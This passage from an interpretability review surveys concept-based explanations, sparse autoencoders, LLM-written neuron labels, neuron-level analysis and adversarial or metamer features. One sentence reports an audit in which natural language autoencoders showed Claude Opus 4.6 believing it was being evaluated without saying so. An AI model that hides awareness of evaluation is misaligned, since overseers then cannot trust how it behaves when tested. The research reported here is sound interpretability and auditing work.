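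specificity = performance from the correct part − performance from other parts.

If wing attributes are as easy to predict from the head as from the wing, specificity is zero. This alone would not prove that the network has mixed information between parts, because a bird's head and wings often have related colours. Aniraj and colleagues therefore ran each network again with the attention between parts cut off, so only real correlations between the parts could help with the prediction.

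Cutting the links raised DINOv3's specificity from 0.019 to 0.070 on birds and from 0.036 to 0.266 on celebrity faces. The larger gain on faces makes sense, since wearing a hat has little to do with smiling. Specificity rose for all seven networks that could run with and without the links, though for one it rose only from 0.033 to 0.040 on birds.

They then looked at chest X-rays, where a model might detect a disease from the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. In a network trained on these images, the region that best predicted a finding overlapped with the radiologists' outline 53% of the time, or 62% without mixing. The test was lenient, since any overlap counted. A model that they trained to find the regions and then process each one separately reached 76%, compared with 58% for a version without the separate processing. The first model needed roughly twice the computation. When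 they only weakened the links between regions instead of cutting them, the figure was 28%, which suggests that a network can learn to use even weak links.

### Encoding each region alone

Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of existing part-based classifiers depends on this mixing. In their isolation audit, they passed each region that a model uses in its explanations through the transformer separately, with all other patches removed. The model then classified the bird from these encodings.

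They tested transformer versions of several designs. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT compare patches with prototypes. PDiscoFormer divides the bird into parts it discovers without labels, and a model by Zhu and colleagues stores prototypes for such parts. Sum-of-Parts (SOP) already encodes groups of patches separately. The figures are accuracy on CUB.

| Model | Original | Regions encoded alone | Alone, after retraining |
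|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

One objection to the second column is that a transformer trained only on whole photographs may fail on an isolated head simply because that kind of image is unfamiliar. To allow for this, Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last blocks and the classifier on isolated regions.

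PDiscoFormer then recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost. Its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the birds, and most of its loss does not show that the design needs leaked information. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of 40 points, and ProtoViT 15 of 82. These two have smaller transformers, and ProtoViT's regions are small clusters of patches. ProtoViT's accuracy reached 44.8% when the researchers gave it whole body parts as regions, so the small size of its usual regions explains some of its failure.

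A retrained PDiscoFormer is a different model, so its success doesn't show that the original relied on the same local evidence. The original models also didn't get the same extra training. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% originally and 84.7% after retraining in isolation, and removing information can hardly explain that gain. The retrained figures are best read as a test of what each design can do with local evidence.

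A second test left the models as they were and changed the pixels. For each region, Tomczyk and colleagues painted it over and measured how much of its credited evidence survived:

retained evidence = Σ |evidence with the region removed| ÷ Σ |evidence in the full image|.

If a model assigns 4.0 points to a head and still assigns 3.3 after somebody paints over the head, it has retained 83% of the evidence. The five part- and prototype-based models retained from 62% to 108%, depending on the model and on whether the researchers used the average colour, blurring or noise. Retention can exceed 100% because removing a region can raise its score. The 108% came from blurring, which leaves some of the part's colour in place.

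Some of the surviving evidence may not come from the image at all, though Tomczyk and colleagues attribute it to the rest of the image. ProtoViT's regions kept 82.5% of their evidence when painted over with the average colour, but removing everything except the region changed the evidence by only 9.8%. Much of the score seems to be a baseline that survives either change. This is still a fault in the explanation, since the user sees points credited to the head that would be there without it, but it is a different fault from using evidence from the wing. The change after removing everything outside the region is a better measure of how much evidence comes from elsewhere in the image, and it ranged from 8% to 52% across the five models.

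### A classifier built from isolated parts

The alternative that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts without using part labels. The patches of each part go through the transformer alone, and the model compares the result with a learned prototype of that part for every species. The part's contribution to a species' score is

scale × share of the object's area × (similarity − 1).

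A perfect match contributes zero, and anything else lowers the species' score. Parts encoded separately cannot show relations between parts, such as whether the head matches the wings, so the model also encodes at most 15 pairs of parts and attributes what it learns from each pair to that pair. The species' score is the exact sum of these contributions.

The best way to judge the effect of isolation is to compare this model with a version that has the same parts but full attention. With full attention, painted-over parts retained 86.0% of their evidence, and removing the other parts changed a part's evidence by 20.4%. In the isolated version, the figures were 5.9% and zero. The researchers trained each version for the way it was used, so unfamiliar inputs are a less plausible explanation for the contrast than they are in the audit. Ordinary training seems to encourage mixing, since the full-attention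 figure was only 8.2% before the last blocks were trained on birds.

Isolation lowered accuracy on CUB by 0.7 percentage points with the larger transformer, from 92.6% to 91.9%, and by up to 3.2 points on aircraft and cars. These drops are much smaller than one might expect from the audit of the older models.

Tomczyk and colleagues also ranked the parts of 200 test photographs by their claimed contributions and by how much removing each part affected the prediction. The correlation between the rankings was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the others. The high figure largely follows from IsoPartFormer's design, because removing a part mostly removes that part's own term from a sum. It still confirms that the model works as intended, and users of an explanation need the claimed contributions to match the real effects. Separate encoding alone does not ensure this match, since SOP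 borrowed very little between regions but had a correlation of only 0.04.

The isolation has two small exceptions. The model uses features from the whole photograph to choose the boundaries of the parts, and a part's weight depends on how large the rest of the object is. So the rest of the bird can still affect which pixels count as "head" and how much weight they get.

A pilot study with 33 people was less encouraging. Participants saw explanations and chose the true species from four candidates. They were right 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with a saliency method, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer, which is no better than guessing. They correctly predicted the model's own answer 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 46.5% with ProtoViT. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The study does not establish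 that IsoPartFormer has an advantage over ProtoViT, though it was too small to rule one out. ProtoViT's explanations did far worse in the tests of faithfulness, so people may be unable to tell from looking at an explanation whether its evidence came from the part it shows.

### What a part-based explanation can claim

A highlighted leg in an ordinary transformer supports only the claim that the model used the features stored at the leg's position. Showing that the leg itself supplied the evidence requires either removing the leg and checking that the score falls, or building the model so that information from the rest of the image cannot reach that position.

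Even then, the explanation shows where the evidence was but not what it was. A "leg colour" score computed entirely from the leg could depend on the leg's length. The compression artefacts that misled ProtoPNet were present in every patch, so isolating the patches would not have removed them.

A model that uses evidence from elsewhere may well be right, just as a birder who cannot see a bird's tail can often infer the tail's colour from the species. But this becomes a problem when the score's name suggests an observation. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if a "curved beak" score really tracks the species, the rest of the model learns to treat the score as evidence about the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then changes something other than what they meant to change.

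## Human concepts as the yardstick for networks already trained

Most networks have no unit called "curved beak", because nobody trained them on concept labels. Researchers can still measure such a network against a list of human concepts without changing its weights.

### Network Dissection and TCAV

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to label the individual units of an image network. It needs photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts and textures. For each photograph x, the method marks the area M(x) where a unit is most active, which means in the top 0.5% of that unit's activations over all the photographs. It compares this with the area L(x) that people outlined for a concept:

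IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

This "intersection over union" is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over all the photographs. If a unit's active areas cover 1,000 pixels, the outlined wings cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, then the union is 2,000 pixels and the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25.

The unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels.

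Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and others introduced in 2018, measures whether a class score is sensitive to a concept. The user collects pictures of stripes, for example, along with random pictures. As in a post-hoc bottleneck model, a linear classifier finds the direction v in activation space that best separates the two sets, which is the concept activation vector. For a photograph with activations a, the sensitivity of the zebra score h is

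S = ∇h(a) · v,

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation increases. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so adding a little "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If that holds for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones shows what score to expect by chance.

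### One network, two sets of explanations

Both methods depend on a probe dataset, the collection of labelled images that supplies the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They used two standard image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to produce separate explanations of the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

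One simple method predicts a network's answers from labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used the ADE20k collection, and by plaything and road when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons with both collections, and the two names were very different for 60 of them. Neuron 239, for example, was a pool-table detector according to ADE20k and a horse detector according to Pascal. A neuron's score for the other collection's concept was usually below the 0.04 threshold, which suggests that most of these neurons did not detect both concepts.

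The TCAV directions also differed. For 32 concepts that a linear classifier could detect well in both collections, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

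Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still measure the same thing. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, so that every image gives (u, u). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both give every image a score of u. TCAV can still give opposite results for them. If the zebra score is three times the first activation minus the second, it rises along (1, 0) and falls along (0, 1). Directions learned from two probe datasets could therefore identify the same pictures as striped but lead to opposite conclusions about whether stripes count in favour of a zebra.

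### Concepts that are harder than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first detects the toilet, then uses it to identify the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this is plausible by measuring how well a linear classifier on a network's features could detect each concept. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the true cases above the others and allows a fair comparison between rare and common categories. The median was 37.5% for the scene classes and 7.6% for the concepts. For CUB, the figures were 65.9% for the species and 2.3% for the attributes.

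In one explanation of "bathroom", all five top concepts were harder to detect than bathrooms themselves. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets came closest at 39.9%, and bathtubs scored 11.1%. In a sample of ten scene classes, every explanation included at least one concept harder to detect than the class itself.

Several weak clues can support a strong conclusion. For example, five independent clues that are each right 70% of the time give the right answer by majority vote 84% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. But a network that detects bathtubs so poorly probably doesn't recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. It may use something that happens to accompany bathtubs and is not on the list.

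The researchers also asked 125 people to use explanations of this kind. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
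| 10 example images, no concepts | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People took longer and missed more concepts when the lists were longer, but they predicted the network's answer about as well with 8 concepts as with 32. When participants chose the length they preferred, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% picked 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit reflects what people prefer, since the study did not test how well they do with more. It is far below the 1,197 concepts that Network Dissection can draw on.

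### Starting without a list

Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of choosing a list by learning a dictionary from the network's own activations. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a common version. An encoder turns the activations a into a strength h for every item in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the items' directions to rebuild the activations:

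h = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + c)

â = W_D h + b.

ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero, so no item has a negative strength. The columns of W_D are the items' directions, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hⱼ,

averaged over the data. The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction, and the sum of the strengths keeps most items at zero.

If the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second rebuilds the activations exactly, with a total strength of 7. Using 5 of the third direction alone also rebuilds them exactly, with a total strength of 5. Training favours the second option because the penalty is smaller when the total strength is lower.

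The shorter description does not always match the network's computation. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "round", and the network uses the two separately. If red things in the data are often round, the dictionary may still include a "red and round" item. People would find it easy to name, although no later step of the network uses the combination as a unit.

The dictionary's form also limits what it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analysed which inputs can activate an item in each of three common designs. With ReLU, an item is active only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets an item to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold. For one item to match one concept in either design, a flat boundary must therefore separate that concept from everything else.

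Some concepts do not meet this condition. For example, a network might store an object's position in a queue as a distance of 1, 2 or 3 along a single direction. An item can respond to everything above 1.5 or to everything below 2.5, but no single item can respond only to the object in second place. Two items together could identify that object, though neither would mean "second place" by itself.

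TopK, the third design, keeps the k strongest items for every input and sets the rest to zero. It can separate some concepts that ReLU cannot, as long as they lie at different angles. But k is fixed, while concepts differ in how many directions they need. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent truth along one direction and the days of the week as a circle, which takes two. They designed SpaDE to handle both problems, and it found concepts that the other designs had missed.

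*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways for a dictionary to represent a shape such as the circle of weekdays. It can contain a few directions that together span the circle's plane, or separate landmarks around the circle. A landmark for Tuesday would be easy to label, but a reader could not infer the circle from the label "Tuesday" alone, or from a single direction in the plane.

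A dictionary also leaves some of the activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time typically reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The figure is an extrapolation and is now two years old. Even so, it shows that a model may depend heavily on the part that a dictionary misses, so a small reconstruction error was poor evidence that the dictionary contained everything important.

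### Labels written by language models

Sparsity and flat boundaries are assumptions about geometry, and they don't require a feature to make sense to people. Human concepts become relevant again when someone has to name the items in a dictionary. There can be tens of thousands of items, so researchers usually have a language model name them.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys these methods. OpenAI researchers first applied the best-known one to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model is given the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s". A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and a new passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on every word. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

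Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8. A neuron with a low score may still have a coherent function. The score could be low because the first model missed the pattern, because the simulator applied a good description badly, or because the pattern has no short description in English, and the score doesn't show which. If researchers discard low-scoring items, or choose the dictionary with the most high-scoring ones, they select for features that a language model can put into words. Feldhus and Kopf add that the describing models often write overly broad summaries, which can make an item look more familiar than it is.

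*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) makes words part of the autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. The reconstruction error also gives some idea of how much the text leaves out, which an ordinary label does not. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require the text to describe the activation truthfully.

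### The strong feature hypothesis

If dictionaries of features keep growing, researchers might eventually list everything a model represents and check that none of it is dangerous. This plan depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that every variable a network computes with is a direction in its activation space, and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand on its own. If both claims are true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole computation. There is good evidence that networks represent many features as directions, but it doesn't fully support either claim.

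The second premise is open to question. "Dog" seems to be a single concept, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network that represents both has one feature or two. Enlarging the dictionary of features may not help. A network could represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large enough dictionary might store all nine combinations instead. That dictionary would be more detailed but would hide the simple way the network combines colour with shape.

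One reply is that the network determines how finely to divide things, as with the car neuron that split up in Cammarata's larger models. That answers the worry for any given model, as long as researchers look at the units the model uses, but it gives no reason to expect every one of those units to match a human concept.

Another objection to the second premise is that a variable may have a clear function without standing for anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might have something similar. Nobody could identify such a counter from the texts that activate it most. Tigges and colleagues get around this problem by tracing which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output. People might recognise a counter by its place in such a circuit. But this approach requires dropping the assumption that people can understand each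 item on its own.

The objection to the first premise is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a variable. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions. The choice is stored somewhere, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing without representing that goal. If a model pursued a goal this way, researchers looking for a "goal" feature would find nothing.

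The chess example may not carry over to language models, because they do not run an explicit search as a chess program does. Some evidence also suggests that knowledge spread across a network can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is much weaker evidence about goals or plans than about facts, since goals and plans may not have a comparable set of related concepts.

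Researchers can still use dictionaries if the strong hypothesis is false. A deception feature that affects a model's answers is worth finding even if the dictionary leaves out other features. The hypothesis matters when someone wants to conclude from the absence of such a feature that the model does not deceive.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that much of this work had not needed dictionaries, because a network's own neurons are easy enough to understand. Earlier ratings of neurons had been low. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 in a 2023 Anthropic study, and that OpenAI's labelling project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

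Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many mixtures that once looked arbitrary can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

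Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone could count these as one topic or three. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and would trust the way the network groups things. That is a reasonable way to study the network, but "one job" then means whatever a neuron does, as long as a person can see how the things it responds to are related.

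Tigges and colleagues tested a related claim on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron's function. A judge model given only the description distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

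Random text is an easy comparison because a vague description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other writing. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

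A low share of active neurons is also less reassuring in a large model, because it can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could perhaps understand any one of these neurons and still be unable to follow what 286,000 do together.

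Transformers do much of their computing in blocks of neurons called MLPs, which read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to hold more features than it has dimensions, but thinks, on theoretical grounds, that representing more features than there are neurons in an MLP would cause too much interference. If so, single neurons could be readable, but reading the information that passes between them would still require a dictionary.

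Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read what a neuron adds with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique that finds internal patterns, each corresponding to a particular word (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such patterns as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

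If a neuron adds something that has no word, the lens may show nothing or only a loosely related word. The 1% is therefore good evidence that neurons rarely add two nameable concepts at once, but weak evidence about anything else they add. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that noise corrupts some of the lens's readings, and their improved version filters out spurious words.

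The earlier ratings and the new ones all measure whether a person or a language model can put a neuron's behaviour into words. Practical tests rely less on this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons partly by their descriptions and the texts that activate them, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So the descriptions pick out neurons with roughly the right effects, though the comparison with trained classifiers suggests that a well-named neuron often misses part of the category.

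testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of this research is to anticipate what models will do in situations unlike their training data. A description that researchers have checked on ordinary text may not hold there. The same neuron could do something else, much as neuron 239 changed from a pool-table detector to a horse detector when the photographs changed.

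### Concept cones

If bottleneck models contain concepts that people chose, and autoencoders contain features that a program discovered, one can ask how far the two agree. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare them by treating both as sets of directions in the same activation space. Strengths are never negative in either kind of model, so each set of directions can produce only certain combinations. Together these form the concept cone:

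cone(D) = { α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … , with every α ≥ 0 }.

Suppose an autoencoder has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A human concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone, because it equals 0.35 of the first plus 0.75 of the second. The direction (0, 1) lies outside, because it would require a negative amount of (1, 0). The closest point to it in the cone is (0.48, 0.64).

The coverage score compares the squared length of these best approximations with that of the original directions. In this example it is 1 for the concept inside the cone and 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64 for the one outside, or 0.82 for the two together. The actual method also penalises using many directions. R² measures how well a linear formula can predict the human concept scores from the autoencoder's items, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. An F1 score compares the 20 strongest concepts for each image in the two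 models.

Rocchi and colleagues checked the measures by comparing a trained TopK autoencoder with one that had random weights. Each cell gives the figure for the trained autoencoder, then the figure for the random one.

| Network and images | Coverage | R² | F1 for strongest concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
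| DINOv2, CUB birds | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 |

The random autoencoder had much higher coverage every time. Random directions point everywhere, so their cone takes in a large part of the space and contains many human concepts by chance. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against relying on coverage alone. Yet they recommend the ReLU and JumpReLU designs partly for their high coverage, which on birds was about 0.73 with ResNet-50 and 0.75 with DINOv2, barely more than random directions achieved.

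On ImageNet, the trained autoencoders predicted the human concept scores far better than ones with random weights, so they had learned something related to human categories. On birds, the random autoencoders did almost as well as the trained ones, as did random concept directions in the experiments of Schmalwasser and colleagues. The F1 scores are all low. An autoencoder's items may jointly contain the information in the human concepts, but its strongest items for an image are seldom the concepts that the bottleneck model rates highest.

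The comparison also depends on the bottleneck model. Rocchi and colleagues mainly used a jointly trained one, the kind whose scores are most prone to leakage, though they report similar conclusions with other kinds. An autoencoder that accurately predicts the "black wing" scores may partly be predicting the extra information in them. Rocchi and colleagues treat the human concepts only as a partial check, so an autoencoder can pass while also finding features that people have not named. Researchers who instead chose the autoencoder that agrees best with the human concepts would be less likely to find such features.

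### Bottlenecks built from the network's own features

Some recent methods combine the two approaches by building a concept bottleneck whose vocabulary comes from features the network has already learned. This should help because many concepts on human lists are hard for a network to detect.

De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on an image network's activations and remove items that contribute almost nothing to its accuracy. They then show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate an item and ten that do not, and have it propose a name that is not the name of a class. They regard each name as "only a hypothesis" about what the item does, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images and train a new unit on those labels. The new units serve as the bottleneck in place of the autoencoder's items, and a sparse linear layer computes the answer from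 them.

The resulting units are more likely to match their names than the original items. But they measure what GPT-4.1 recognises in the images, and may differ from the features they were based on. If an item responded to a faint texture that GPT-4.1 described as "speckled breast", the new unit would learn to detect speckled breasts, and the list would no longer include the texture. The model is also a new classifier, so its explanations apply to its own answers, not the original network's.

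MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) reports that the method was more accurate than other bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, while using only five concepts per prediction. De Santis says there that ordinary networks are still more accurate, and the team has not yet solved leakage. Limiting each prediction to five concepts makes it easier to read and leaves less room for hidden information, but each score can still carry some.

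Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the human requirement to filter features. They extract the features from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder and have language models describe them. A language model then scores the descriptions, giving high marks only to concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart, and are not shortcuts such as the background. From the concepts that pass, a program selects a set to reproduce CLIP's representation of the images as closely as possible. The final model rebuilds each image's representation as a weighted sum of a few of these concepts and classifies the result. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original representation.

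The filter removes the background from the vocabulary, but the model may still use it. CLIP's representation of a husky in the snow contains information about the snow, and Gong and colleagues choose their concepts to reproduce that representation closely. Without a concept for snow, the weights on "thick fur" and "pale coat" might shift to compensate. The near-equal accuracy shows that most of the useful information is kept, and some of it could be about the background. If so, the filter would have made the explanation more acceptable to people while the shortcut still influenced the answer.

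## Features that have no human name

Snow is easy to add to a vocabulary because people already have a word for it, but some features that networks use have no name.

A feature may have no human name because people haven't learned it yet. If a chess program relies on a strategic idea that no player has had, players who study enough examples may learn to recognise it, use it in their own games and eventually name it. Other features would not become any simpler with study. If a neuron responds to striped wings, photographs taken at dusk and 300 other unrelated things, people could describe the feature only as a long list. A feature can also be a by-product of the data or the training, like the compression artefacts that ProtoPNet learned to use in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

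Why a feature has no name affects what people can do about it. Players could learn the chess idea and coin a word for it, but a word for the 300 unrelated things would not help anyone recognise them. Engineers might prefer removing an artefact to naming it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that these changes exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a malfunction.

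Their definitions use two classes, such as dogs (y = 1) and cats (y = −1). A feature f gives every photograph x a number, scaled so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1. Its usefulness is

average of y · f(x).

To measure how brittle the feature is, they let an adversary add the most damaging change δ from a set of small permitted changes:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ].

Suppose that "long snout" and a fine pattern of pixels both have a usefulness of 0.5. If the worst permitted change to the image lowers the snout's usefulness to 0.4, the snout is a robust feature. If it lowers the pixel pattern's usefulness to −0.3, the pattern now points to the wrong class, so it is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the snout over the pixel pattern.

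To test whether networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, they picked a new class, changed the pixels slightly until a standard network assigned the photograph to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

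| Training photographs | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled with a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. Under the fixed rule, every dog might be labeled a cat, so a network that learned only from the visible parts of the photographs would classify animals with a dog's snout as cats and get normal photographs wrong. The network can only have reached 43.7% by learning from changes too small for people to notice. With random classes, the visible parts give almost no information about the label, though another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that they give a little.

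Different networks also seem to use similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the photographs relabelled by a fixed rule. The architectures that did best on normal photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Brittle features are not necessarily strange. Goh points out that mixing "furry" with a useless pattern would produce a brittle feature that was useful only because of the fur. Such mixtures can't explain the relabelling results, because the small changes would alter only the useless part and the new network would learn nothing about real cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disagrees in part, arguing that some are small patterns closely tied to features people recognise,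 while others are artefacts of the dataset. Some patterns that look like noise may therefore be part of a feature that already has a name.

### Images that only the network recognises

Vision scientists call two different mixtures of light metamers if they look exactly the same colour to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the activations at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a real photograph. Every later stage computes only from those activations, so the network assigns both images to the same class.

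People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages, which still looked like the original photographs, but little better than guessing with those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found the same decline in networks trained without labels and in two speech-recognition networks, for which listeners had to pick a word from a list of 793.

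A metamer shows what a network ignores. By its last stages, a network may have discarded every difference between a photograph of a dog and an image in which nobody can see a dog. The network may still recognise ordinary dogs by features that people can see. For example, it might detect ears with a unit that certain noise patterns also activate. "Ears" would then be a good description of the unit for ordinary photographs, but an accurate description over all possible images would also have to list those noise patterns.

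Many of these patterns seem to be by-products of one network's training. People were usually bad at recognising a model's metamers when other networks were bad at it too. If the metamers reflected a general difference between networks and people, the other networks should have recognised them. Feather and colleagues also found that the recognisability of a model's metamers is separate from the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Metamers and non-robust features are therefore evidence of two different mismatches with human perception.

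### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators and the champion Lee Sedol with the 37th move of its second game against him. The move was exceptionally strong, but a single move does not reveal the general idea behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

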